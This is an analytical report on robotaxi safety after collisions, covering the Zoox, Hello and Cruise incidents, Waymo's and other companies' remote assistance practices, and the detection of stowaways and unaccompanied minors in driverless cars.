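In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was preparing to turn right and stopped as someone on an electric scooter approached in the kerb lane. The scooter hit the right rear side of the robotaxi and the rider fell, according to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The robotaxi then set off, finished its turn and stopped. Zoox said in a statement quoted in heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* that the vehicle did not touch the rider again. The rider had minor injuries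 and declined medical treatment.

The rider was lucky, because on most cars the rear wheels cut inside the front ones during a turn, so someone lying next to the right rear wheel of a car turning right is in particular danger.

Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that when a vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s (about 1 mph), its software could lose track of a person lying in certain places right beside it. The vehicle might then drive away. Zoox argued that the problem did not arise at higher speeds because the software was very unlikely to lose track of someone while the vehicle was in motion, and if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff.

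But a collision had put the scooter rider there, and the vehicle still moved. Zoox did not say in the filing whether the separate system had registered the impact. A detector tuned to the jolt of a moving vehicle hitting a pedestrian could miss a scooter running into a stationary vehicle, which may produce a much weaker jolt.

Cruise's car moved because it was following a collision procedure, while Zoox's vehicle seems to have simply resumed its trip. A careful post-contact procedure would not have helped unless something had triggered it. This is a good reason to forbid movement whenever a person is lying next to the vehicle, whether or not the software has detected an impact.

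Zoox moved towards such a rule with an update that it said would improve tracking and "further prevent vehicle movement" when a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person was nearby. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the recall covered 270 vehicles. Cruise had kept its cars on the road for three weeks after a far worse injury, but Zoox stopped its driverless service while it looked for the cause and restarted only after installing the update on 21 May.

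### Zhuzhou: a person under a Hello robotaxi

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello, a Chinese bike-sharing company, hit two pedestrians at a crosswalk in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin describe footage of police and bystanders lifting the car to free someone trapped underneath. The Wire China reported that a hospital had told local media both victims were in intensive care. An industry insider quoted in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) thought it might be the first robotaxi crash in China known to have caused serious injuries.

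The best available explanation for the impact comes from an unnamed person, who told The Wire China that street cleaning had left the road slick and the car could not stop in time. This is plausible, because if a wet surface halves the available braking force, the stopping distance at 25 mph rises from 14.5 to 23.5 metres. But the ADS is supposed to adjust the car's speed to road conditions, so the software could still be at fault even if the road was slick.

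The published accounts do not establish whether the car moved after hitting the two people. The footage shows it standing still. If it stopped at once and stayed there, that was the right response, because rescuers could lift it off the victim without a further risk of dragging.

A complaint made a week earlier gives one reason for doubt. Zhou and Lin report that a passenger said her Hello robotaxi had hit another vehicle and driven on for roughly 200 metres to her destination. Chinese traffic rules require drivers to stop immediately after a collision. Hello's customer service told her that a safety operator had intervened, but she had noticed no sign of it. This is weak evidence of how the cars respond to hitting a person, because it is a single complaint and concerns contact with a vehicle.

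Zhang's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* quotes Hello's customer service as saying that the company was cooperating with investigators five days after the Zhuzhou crash. Police later collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026). Hello's local service had not resumed when the database added the case in June 2026.

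| | Cruise | Zoox | Hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle had detected | Woman tracked, then lost just before contact | Fallen rider lost from tracking | Not public |
| What it did after contact | Stopped, then dragged her | Drove off without touching the rider again | Stationary in the footage; earlier movement unknown |
| What the company changed | Collision detection software | Tracking, and limits on moving near people | No published change |

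Cruise and Zoox explained their failures in public recall reports. There is no comparable account of what the car's sensors detected in the Zhuzhou crash, the most serious robotaxi crash reported in China, so other developers can learn very little from it.

### The case for clearing the lane

Cruise had good reasons for wanting its cars out of traffic. A car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance, and stalled Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco before the October crash. Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged the company to have its cars move rather than wait.

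The danger of a rear-end crash depends heavily on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond to a stationary car at night, the middle of the range that Exponent used, needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 133 metres from 65 mph. At 65 mph, a driver who notices the car too late may hit it fast enough to kill people in both vehicles. The impact could also push the stationary car over someone lying under it.

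There is little direct evidence on cars that stay stopped after a collision, but regulators have looked at needless braking. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved pedestrians, cyclists or other unprotected road users, and three caused injuries. Cruise recalled its software in 2024 after accepting that unexpected braking could lead to rear-end collisions (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*). Staying stopped is probably less dangerous than these cases suggest, because a sudden stop gives the traffic behind less warning than a car that has been standing for ten seconds with its hazard lights on.

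In cities, the usual harm from staying stopped is disruption. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in what police provisionally called a system failure. Some riders were stuck for nearly two hours, but there were no reports of injuries, according to FT中文网's *China’s robotaxi race hits a safety pause*. The outage suggests that a single car can usually wait a minute or two in a city street without anyone getting hurt, though one incident cannot prove that stopping in traffic is safe.

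### Comparing the two errors

Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or right against it. Let D be the harm from moving if someone is there, and S the expected harm from staying put until somebody has checked. On average, moving costs pD and staying costs S, so the car should stay whenever

p > S/D

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person and being hit from behind are equally bad. S/D is then the chance of a rear-end crash during the wait, and the car should stay stopped when p, the chance that someone is there, is higher than that. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 on a city street, the car should stay stopped even when it is 99.9 per cent certain that nobody is there. If the chance is 1 in 100 on a freeway, it should stay stopped when p is above 1 per cent.

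In the Cruise crash, p was close to 1 because a person had been directly in front of the bumper a moment earlier and no sensor had recorded her leaving. Staying still would have been right even on a freeway. After a scrape between two cars with nobody on foot nearby, p is tiny, and a car on a freeway should get off the carriageway if it can. The difficult case is an unidentified object on a fast road at night. It might be a piece of tyre or a person, so taking a few seconds to find out is very useful.

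Timing also favours a short wait. Moving the vehicle over a person injures them at once, while the risk of being hit from behind builds gradually. Staff can reduce that risk by warning other drivers or asking the police to close the lane.

Requiring driverless cars to stay stopped after hitting a person would rarely block a road. During its investigation, NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Only five involved a collision, so the rule would have blocked five lanes. The rule should also cover collisions with unidentified objects. This would block more lanes, but the delays would still be small compared with those from ordinary breakdowns and crashes.

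### What a car should establish before it moves

After hitting a person or an unidentified object, a car should not move until everyone it was tracking before the impact is visible again and clear of its wheels' path. This should apply wherever on the car the impact occurred, because Cruise's error shows how unreliable the estimate of that location can be, and the case of Zoox's scooter rider shows that a person at the car's side is also in danger.

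Immediately after a collision with a person, the car should also check its own motion for an unexplained jolt, an anti-lock braking event or a wheel that turns less than the others. At that moment, these signals are strong evidence that the person is under the car, although at other times they can have innocent causes, such as a pothole. Cruise's software recorded these signals and could have used them all to look for the woman. Instead, it used the difference in wheel rotation to diagnose a fault.

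Next, a staff member should check every close-range camera view to confirm that the way is clear. If the cameras don't show enough to tell, the car has to wait until someone at the scene looks underneath. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

Eight minutes is a long time for a car to sit in a freeway lane, so if it has hit an unidentified object there and the camera views appear clear, staff may reasonably accept a small remaining risk and move it to the shoulder. Waymo does this at very low speed, which gives staff more time to notice a problem. But low speed alone does not protect someone underneath, since Cruise's car never exceeded 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. The car should also stop at the first unexplained resistance. Cruise's car took another five seconds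 to stop after its traction control activated, when hard braking could have stopped it in about half a second.

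## What remote staff see, decide and can make the vehicle do

Cruise's remote staff connected too late to stop the car from setting off with the woman underneath. Remote staff can prevent that kind of harm only if they see what has happened in time and can keep the car still. Much of what the public knows about these abilities comes from an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who sent 14 questions to seven developers in February 2026. All seven replied, and his office published their letters in one file, which opens with the reply from the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

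### One request from start to finish

Waymo's remote assistance staff respond to requests from the ADS rather than watching cars for problems. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software then assigns the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question.

The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and other data. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, so at least some agents must also see inside. Others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. Zoox shows its staff what the ADS detects, including sounds, and its planned next action. Motional's agents can approve or replace a plan proposed by the car, but they have no access to cabin cameras or microphones.

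Remote staff may answer a request from the ADS by settling a question of fact or proposing a movement. The ADS remains in control while it waits, and Waymo says its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. When an answer arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors detect. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the ADS may then accept the guidance, request clarification, or reject the guidance and stay in a safe state.

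Waymo gives an example in which an agent suggested a route but the ADS had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The car waited until the road was clear, then backed up to make space. The agent then proposed rejoining the road, and this time the car followed the suggestion.

The exchange usually takes a few seconds, which is too long to avoid a collision because a car at 25 mph covers 11 metres every second. Waymo therefore leaves emergency braking and swerving to the ADS. Even when the car is stationary, an agent's answer about people can be out of date by the time it sets off. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 7 metres in five seconds, so they could enter a path that was clear when the agent looked.

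### Who responds to a suspected collision

Waymo's four support teams have different powers over the car, which the company describes in its letter and January 2026 safety plan.

| Team | What it works from | What it can make the car do |
|---|---|---|
| Rider support | Live trip data, cabin cameras, conversation with the rider | End the trip and pull over, or delay departure |
| Remote assistance | Camera feeds and the ADS's question | Follow a suggested path, if the ADS accepts it |
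| Event response | Camera feeds, contact with riders and police | Creep onto a freeway shoulder, or switch to manual mode for police |
| Roadside assistance | The car itself, at the scene | Leave the scene, by retrieving it |

Waymo says the alert after a suspected collision goes to one or more of remote assistance, rider support and event response, depending on the circumstances. Event response then collects data for the reports that regulators require and arranges towing.

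Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second. The company says in its letter that the ADS will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not staff confirm it, which is a worrying default after the Cruise crash. Waymo does not explain in the letter whether the car first checks for someone underneath or treats collisions with people differently from collisions with vehicles. The car in the Santa Monica collision waited for an agent before moving to the kerb, which suggests the software makes some distinction.

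A fast alert is of little use if the car does not wait for a response. Cruise's car started moving 1.83 seconds after contact. With an alert as fast as Waymo's, an agent would have had about 1.7 seconds to open the camera feeds, understand them and stop the car.

Only event response staff can use the tool that moves a stopped car onto a freeway shoulder from the lane next to it. The tool prompts the car to go forward at 2 mph, or about 9 metres every ten seconds, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training, so there was no evidence of how well it works in live traffic.

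The tool would not help much on an ordinary city street. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents, including the event response team, were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for every agent. In its letter to Markey, Waymo called its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, although it gave both numbers needed to estimate it. The company did not say how many rider support staff it has.

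Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October, so if it had hired nobody since February, there would have been 57 cars for each agent on duty. With 20,000 cars, the February ratio would require about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car than that, because improvements in the ADS have reduced requests per mile.

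Human Progress quotes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, which called 70 a surprisingly small number for a fleet of this size. It is too small for remote staff to be secretly driving the cars. California's data also suggest that they aren't. In the third quarter of 2026, the state counted about 73 stops for remote assistance an hour, which would keep little more than one agent busy if each took a minute. Waymo must therefore be handling many requests that don't involve a stop, keeping a large reserve for busy periods, or both.

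About half of Waymo's remote agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. All event response staff are in the United States. Agents in the Philippines need a driving licence valid there, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in the traffic rules of the places they serve.

Waymo's training includes simulations built from recorded events, and agents must pass a separate test for each type of request. They requalify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo also randomly tests 45 per cent of agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. It measures agents' accuracy and how long they take to answer, and timing them could encourage them to rush.

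In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD independently audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and visited one of its sites for several days. It confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice for remote assistance published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

Republican congressman Buddy Carter and Democratic senator Edward J. Markey have both criticised Waymo's use of overseas staff (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use agents abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of agents lack a US driving licence. It argues that foreign agents may not know American road rules and that distance slows the connection.

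The licence argument has some force, because a licence shows that someone has passed a test on local rules. Waymo's own training could cover the same material, though. The distance argument is weaker. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a centre in the US, and 250 milliseconds between a car and one in the Philippines. An extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds.

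### Remote advice and remote driving

Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only advise it, because every steering or braking correction depends on an up-to-date picture. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

Waymo and Zoox say their staff never drive remotely. Zoox's remote staff, whom it calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", can assess a scene or suggest a path, but the ADS decides whether and how to follow it. Tesla allows direct control as a last resort. Its staff can take over when the car is stationary or barely moving and then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also nudge it forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, change the destination and reboot its systems.

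| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Several US centres | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Driving licence | US or Philippine | Required | US, held for at least three years |
| One-way delay | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (Philippines) | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |
| Direct remote driving | No, but staff can prompt a 2 mph move to the shoulder | No | Up to 10 mph |

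Tesla argues that remote operators can quickly drive a car out of a bad position without waiting for police or a company crew. That would have helped the ambulance in Austin.

But 10 mph is fast for someone watching through a camera. Suppose the picture takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator needs one second to react and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. At 10 mph, the car travels 5.8 metres before it begins to brake, compared with 1.2 metres at 2 mph.

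Tesla says it limits acceleration and checks connection quality before accepting commands. It says it may also restrict some functions depending on the car's situation, but does not specify whether a collision with a person is one of those situations, though it should be. It also does not explain whether the car would brake by itself if someone stepped in front of it during remote driving.

### The wrong answer in Austin

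Every company told Markey that its vehicles can reject unsafe advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children, after remote staff gave the vehicle a wrong answer. The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

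Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The agent worked in Michigan, so the concern about overseas licences probably doesn't apply. A slow connection also seems an unlikely explanation, because the signals were active both before and after the question. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the picture or been in a hurry, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not include what the agent saw.

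The car's ability to reject advice did not help with this kind of question. The ADS can check a path suggested by an agent for obstacles, but it has little basis for overruling an agent's answer about what something is. It requests that answer because its own sensors have not settled the matter. The same problem would arise if staff had to decide whether someone was under the car, because the sensors cannot see there.

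The software should therefore require more evidence for an answer that allows the car to move than for one that keeps it still. Suppose the ADS estimates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents get such questions wrong 1 per cent of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 8 per cent. That is far too high when waiting would delay the car by perhaps half a minute and driving on could kill a child. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

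Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of its problems with school buses. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve them. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later began investigating another Waymo that passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

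### Lost connections, narrow views and too many requests

If a whole centre of remote staff fails, Waymo moves its work to another. If a single car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional and Nuro also program their cars to reach a safe state without help. Relying on the car alone is sensible when it is in moving traffic, but not when it has just hit someone.

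Even with a working connection, an agent handling one car may miss what is happening around it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout. To clear a jam like that, someone has to work out which car should move first, which is difficult if staff treat every request as a separate problem.

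During that blackout, Waymo's cars also sent so many requests to confirm traffic light outages that a backlog formed. Such surges are hard to staff for. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request in the same minute and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer one. Seventy agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes. A request from a car with someone trapped underneath must not wait in the same queue. Waymo's separate event response team should help, but a regional emergency could overload that team too.

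Zoox tracks in real time how busy its tacticians are. When necessary, it brings in more tacticians, transfers work between centres or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road can keep a backlog from growing, but it does little for cars already stuck.

### Safeguard or hidden dependency

Markey's staff argue that if driverless cars often need human guidance, they are less autonomous than their makers claim. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need it. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure, because the ADS resolves most of them itself. That is reasonable, but Markey also asked for a much better measure of dependence, the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

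Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but without the total number of sessions, it's unclear whether the cars need less help overall.

People also disagree about what to call the staff who help. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. *Changing Lanes* compares them to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, while Waymo's agents answer single questions. The Austin case partly supports Koopman,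 because the agent's one-word answer decided whether the car passed the bus, even though the agent never touched the controls.

Some cars pull over when they lose contact. Markey's staff see this as further evidence that the cars depend on remote help, while the companies consider it proof that the cars are safe without it. For most traffic problems the companies have the better argument, since a car that can stop safely by itself needs people mainly to help it finish the trip and move out of the way.

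Their argument is much weaker when someone is hurt. Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect "the safety of the truck", but an injured person beside the truck may depend on remote staff to call an ambulance, and someone underneath a robotaxi may depend on them to keep it still. In those cases the remote team is part of the safety system, and the public needs to know how quickly and accurately it responds.

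Lawmakers have focused on who the remote staff are and how many there should be. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a forthcoming bill on where remote staff are located, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised city bill in Washington, DC, would let an agency set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require driving licences.

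Requiring staff to work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake in Austin. A fixed ratio of staff to cars would stop companies from cutting staff too far, but it would not guarantee quick answers when hundreds of cars need help at once. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer after a collision would address delays directly. Regulators could also require companies to report wrong answers that led a car to move, even when nobody was hurt.

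## Detecting people inside the vehicle, including those who should not be there

Waymo's staff can look into the cabin, but they usually do so only when something prompts them, so whether they find a person who should not be there depends on which events in the car raise an alert. Most known alerts concern seats, belts and doors, and a man lying in the trunk affects none of these.

### What the car can detect

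According to Waymo's January 2026 safety plan, the customer's phone unlocks the doors, either when the customer taps a button in the app or when the car detects that the customer is close. A chime then greets the customer by name. These steps confirm that the car is matched to the right account, but they don't identify who gets in or detect whether somebody is already inside.

Cameras and weight sensors check which seats passengers are using and whether they have buckled up, according to InsideEVs' *Woman Orders Waymo In Los Angeles For Her Daughter*. If a belt stays unbuckled, the car plays a reminder, and rider support may speak to the passenger. At the end of the trip, the car checks for forgotten belongings such as a phone or wallet. If it detects one, it plays a message through the outside speakers and notifies the rider's phone before driving off.

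The cabin cameras record video during trips, but staff don't watch all of it. According to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*, Waymo says that support workers "may review video under certain circumstances" and can watch live in more urgent ones. The plan lists checking for dirt, lost items, emergencies and broken rules among the cameras' uses.

| Equipment | When it works | What it can miss |
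|---|---|---|
| Door and trunk latches | All the time | Whatever is behind a closed door |
| Seat and belt sensors | During the trip | Anyone who is not on a seat |
| Cabin cameras | Recording during trips; staff look when prompted | Anyone behind the seats or under a coat |
| Voice link to rider support | During calls | Anyone who cannot start or answer a call |
| Check for forgotten items | End of the trip | Anything that enters afterwards |

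### The man in the trunk

A Waymo customer in Los Angeles found a man in the car's trunk on Monday 8 December 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *'Waymo problems'* (2025) reports that Waymo confirmed he had got in after the previous rider left the trunk open. The man said "the people" had put him there. The car drove to its next pickup with him inside, and nobody has publicly explained how the trunk came to be shut.

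According to the AI Incident Database, the man was discovered during the next trip. However, CBS News Los Angeles' *Woman in Los Angeles found man inside Waymo trunk before ride* describes the customer's video, which shows the car pulling up and a door opening with the man already behind the back seat. He complained that the car wouldn't let him out. The woman pulled her daughter away, cancelled the ride and called 911. Police detained him on the pavement but did not arrest him, and they told FOX 11 Los Angeles that no crime had occurred (*Woman finds man hiding in trunk of self-driving Waymo in Los Angeles*).

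Waymo did not tell the Los Angeles Times whether the car's sensors could detect the man in the trunk. But he could have passed every check even if all the equipment worked. He got in after the previous rider had left, so the search for forgotten items had probably finished. The trunk was shut, so the latch indicated that the car was ready to drive. The seat sensors correctly registered empty seats, and the seat backs probably hid him from the cabin cameras. Even a remote agent prompted by the ADS to confirm that the cabin was empty could reasonably have done so. The next customer's phone then unlocked the doors as usual.

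The outside sensors had the best chance of detecting him. If they were running, they should have tracked a pedestrian who walked up to an open trunk and never walked away. Software that assumes a person who disappears at the front bumper is under the car should also assume that a person who disappears at an open trunk is inside it.

Waymo called the experience "unacceptable" and said it was making changes. It told CBS News Los Angeles that it already had ways to deal with such situations and was improving them, but did not say what they were. The key updates listed in the safety plan it filed seven weeks later include letting riders honk the horn and having staff order a replacement car, but none involves trunks. The list isn't exhaustive, so Waymo may have made a change without announcing it.

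A later case suggests that checks between trips still miss things. *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Stefano Scalia boarded a Waymo in San Francisco on 17 November 2026 and found a loaded handgun in the back seat. He first took it for a novelty lighter. Scalia, a former firearms instructor, unloaded it safely, which most customers could not have done. Waymo used trip data to identify the rider responsible. The car either did not detect the gun or detected it and still went on to the next customer.

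In both cases the customer found the person. After the trunk case, Waymo reminded riders to check any car before getting in. The advice is sensible, but a company shouldn't rely on it. Waymo also serves blind riders, who find the car by its horn or a chime and can't look behind the back seat.

### Checking the car between trips

The easiest improvement is to check the cargo area whenever a rider leaves the trunk open. The car should not accept another trip until software or a staff member has finished the check. InsideEVs notes that cargo areas typically have less sensor coverage than the seats, so the check would probably require a small camera and a light. Software could compare each new picture with one of the empty trunk and send only the doubtful cases to staff.

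A camera can't see through a blanket, but radar can detect the breathing of someone underneath. When a person's chest moves a distance d towards the radar, the wave's round trip becomes 2d shorter, and the phase of the echo changes by

φ = 4πd/λ

where λ is the wavelength. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a chest movement of just 1 mm shifts the phase by 144 degrees, or two-fifths of a full cycle. The signal repeats with each breath, which helps software to separate it from other movement. Carmakers already use this kind of radar to detect children left in parked cars.

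Radar is particularly well suited to checks between trips, when the car should be empty, because the software does not have to count passengers or work out who is sitting where. The car must stay still long enough for the radar to record several breaths, perhaps 15 seconds. Metal can block the signal, and a passer-by leaning on the car could cause a false alarm.

An inside release would let a trapped person out even if every sensor had missed them, and pulling it could also alert rider support. US safety rules require a release in the enclosed trunk of a sedan, but generally not in the cargo area of a hatchback or SUV. The car in Los Angeles was almost certainly a Jaguar I-PACE, which is an SUV, because California did not approve the Ojai for paid driverless rides until August 2026. Waymo would not say whether the man could have freed himself.

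### What false alarms would cost

Waymo gives no error rates for its seat sensors, cabin cameras or search for forgotten items, so the figures below are illustrations based on 500,000 trips a week and a fleet of 4,000 cars.

Suppose a sensor checks the trunk after every trip and wrongly detects a person 1 per cent of the time. That produces 5,000 false alarms a week. If staff can dismiss each one in a minute from a picture, the work takes 83 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If a crew has to spend an hour visiting each car, it takes 125 full-time jobs, and thousands of customers have to wait for another car. Radar without a camera would therefore be expensive, because staff would have no picture to check.

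False alarms also affect how carefully people look. If a real stowaway turns up once in a million trips, staff would see 10,000 false alarms for every real stowaway and would soon expect to find nothing. If the trunk opens on one trip in 20, checking only after those trips would cut the number of false alarms to 500. If software then examined a picture and wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of those, staff would see five false alarms for each real case.

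The delay would be small. The average car makes about 125 trips a week, so a 15-second check after each trip would take about 31 minutes a week. Checking only after trips in which the trunk was opened would take less than two minutes a week.

These checks would catch a stowaway who got in through the trunk, but a check that relies on the trunk latch would miss someone who slipped in through a side door and lay on the floor. The car should therefore also check the cabin whenever a door opens between trips.

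### Recognising a child who is travelling alone

Unaccompanied minors are harder to detect than stowaways because they sit in the seats, fasten their belts and behave like customers. Waymo offers teen accounts in eight areas, including Phoenix, Dallas and Miami, but not in California, where even a visiting teenager with an account must ride with an adult.

Waymo also tells customers not to order a car for someone else, but the phone check cannot enforce this, because a parent can unlock the car, put a child inside and walk away. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* reports that cabin cameras help identify riders who break the age rule, but that the rule is hard to enforce.

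In spring 2026, riders began reporting that support agents had called during trips and asked their age. In one video, an agent said that Waymo had received a notification of a minor in the car. The passenger replied that she was 31, according to *Waymo is carding some riders* (2026). Seema Amble, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was asked a similar question, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo*. Waymo said it was still refining the system.

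The company has not explained what triggers the notification. It says it does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify individuals, but software can estimate someone's age from a picture without identifying them.

Such estimates are least useful near the legal limit. Suppose the software's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years, so that about two-thirds of its estimates fall within four years of the rider's true age. The table shows how often it would flag riders of different ages if it flagged everyone it estimates to be under 18, or everyone it estimates to be under 25.

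| Rider's real age | Flagged if they look under 18 | Flagged if they look under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77% | 99% |
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 21 | 23% | 84% |
| 31 | Less than 0.1% | 7% |

The software would miss almost a quarter of 15-year-olds at the lower threshold and very few at the higher one, but at the higher one staff would have to question most 21-year-olds. Dim light, hats and masks would make the results worse at both thresholds. The call to the 31-year-old does not show which threshold Waymo uses, or even that it uses age-estimation software. In a service this large, even a rare error would happen often enough for somebody to film it.

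The phone's location would be a useful second signal. If the phone that ordered the car stays at the pickup point while the car drives away, the account holder is probably not on board. This would detect a parent who orders a car for a child and stays behind, but not a teenager logged in to a parent's account on their own phone. Combining the two signals would let staff question fewer adults.

Minors have continued to ride since the age checks began. In July 2026, a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, California, that two passengers looked drunk on the internal camera and seemed to be firing a gun out of the window (Katsuyama, 2026, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*). The riders were 15 and the guns were toys (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). In September, San Francisco police detained two juvenile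 riders after a Waymo pulled over, and found a rifle in the car (Police1, 2026, *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun*). These cases were discovered because of what the riders were doing or carrying, so we can infer little from them about how many quieter children ride unnoticed.

Detecting a child is only useful if the response is safe. Ending the trip at once could leave a ten-year-old alone on an unfamiliar street. Unless there is immediate danger, it would be better to keep the child in the car, stay on the line with them, and call the account holder to arrange for an adult to meet the car.

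### California's dispute over lone minors

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include Uber and Lyft drivers, filed a complaint against Waymo with the California Public Utilities Commission in March 2026. The union wants the commission to fine Waymo, impose further requirements and suspend its permit. The commission's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), issued in August, sets out both sides' positions.

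Waymo admits that unaccompanied minors have used its service but denies that this broke the law. A 2020 order requires companies to make driverless cars available only for adults to charter, and Waymo argues that it may therefore carry a minor if an adult booked the car. But Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes the order as stating that "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle". It also reports that the commission refused Waymo's request to change the rule. If the quotation is accurate, Waymo's reading is hard to defend.

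Waymo also argues that SEIU cannot bring the case on behalf of drivers who themselves break the rules by carrying unaccompanied minors. That argument may affect SEIU's right to complain, but it doesn't affect whether a child is safe in a car without a driver.

SEIU wanted a hearing on whether Waymo had taken all reasonable measures to keep lone minors out. A hearing could produce the first public evidence of how well the detection works. Waymo said no hearing was necessary because the facts were not in dispute. Under the August timetable, opening briefs are due on 7 December 2026 and a decision should follow by late February 2027.

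In May, the commission's licensing staff asked Waymo how it prevents minors from riding alone. Waymo described its age requirement for accounts, how it detects minors in the car and intervenes, its penalties, and its procedures for when Waymo staff find a child. The commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August, in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They found that Waymo had answered the question and that its safety plan was complete, but they published no figures on how many minors the system catches or misses.

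The commission is also considering whether to let minors ride alone, and what extra safeguards and reporting to require if it does. If minors were allowed, a system that recognises that a lone passenger looks 15 would also need to confirm that a parent had agreed to the trip. A linked teen account could confirm this, but only if the teenager in the seat is the account holder.

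## Riders who do not respond and medical emergencies

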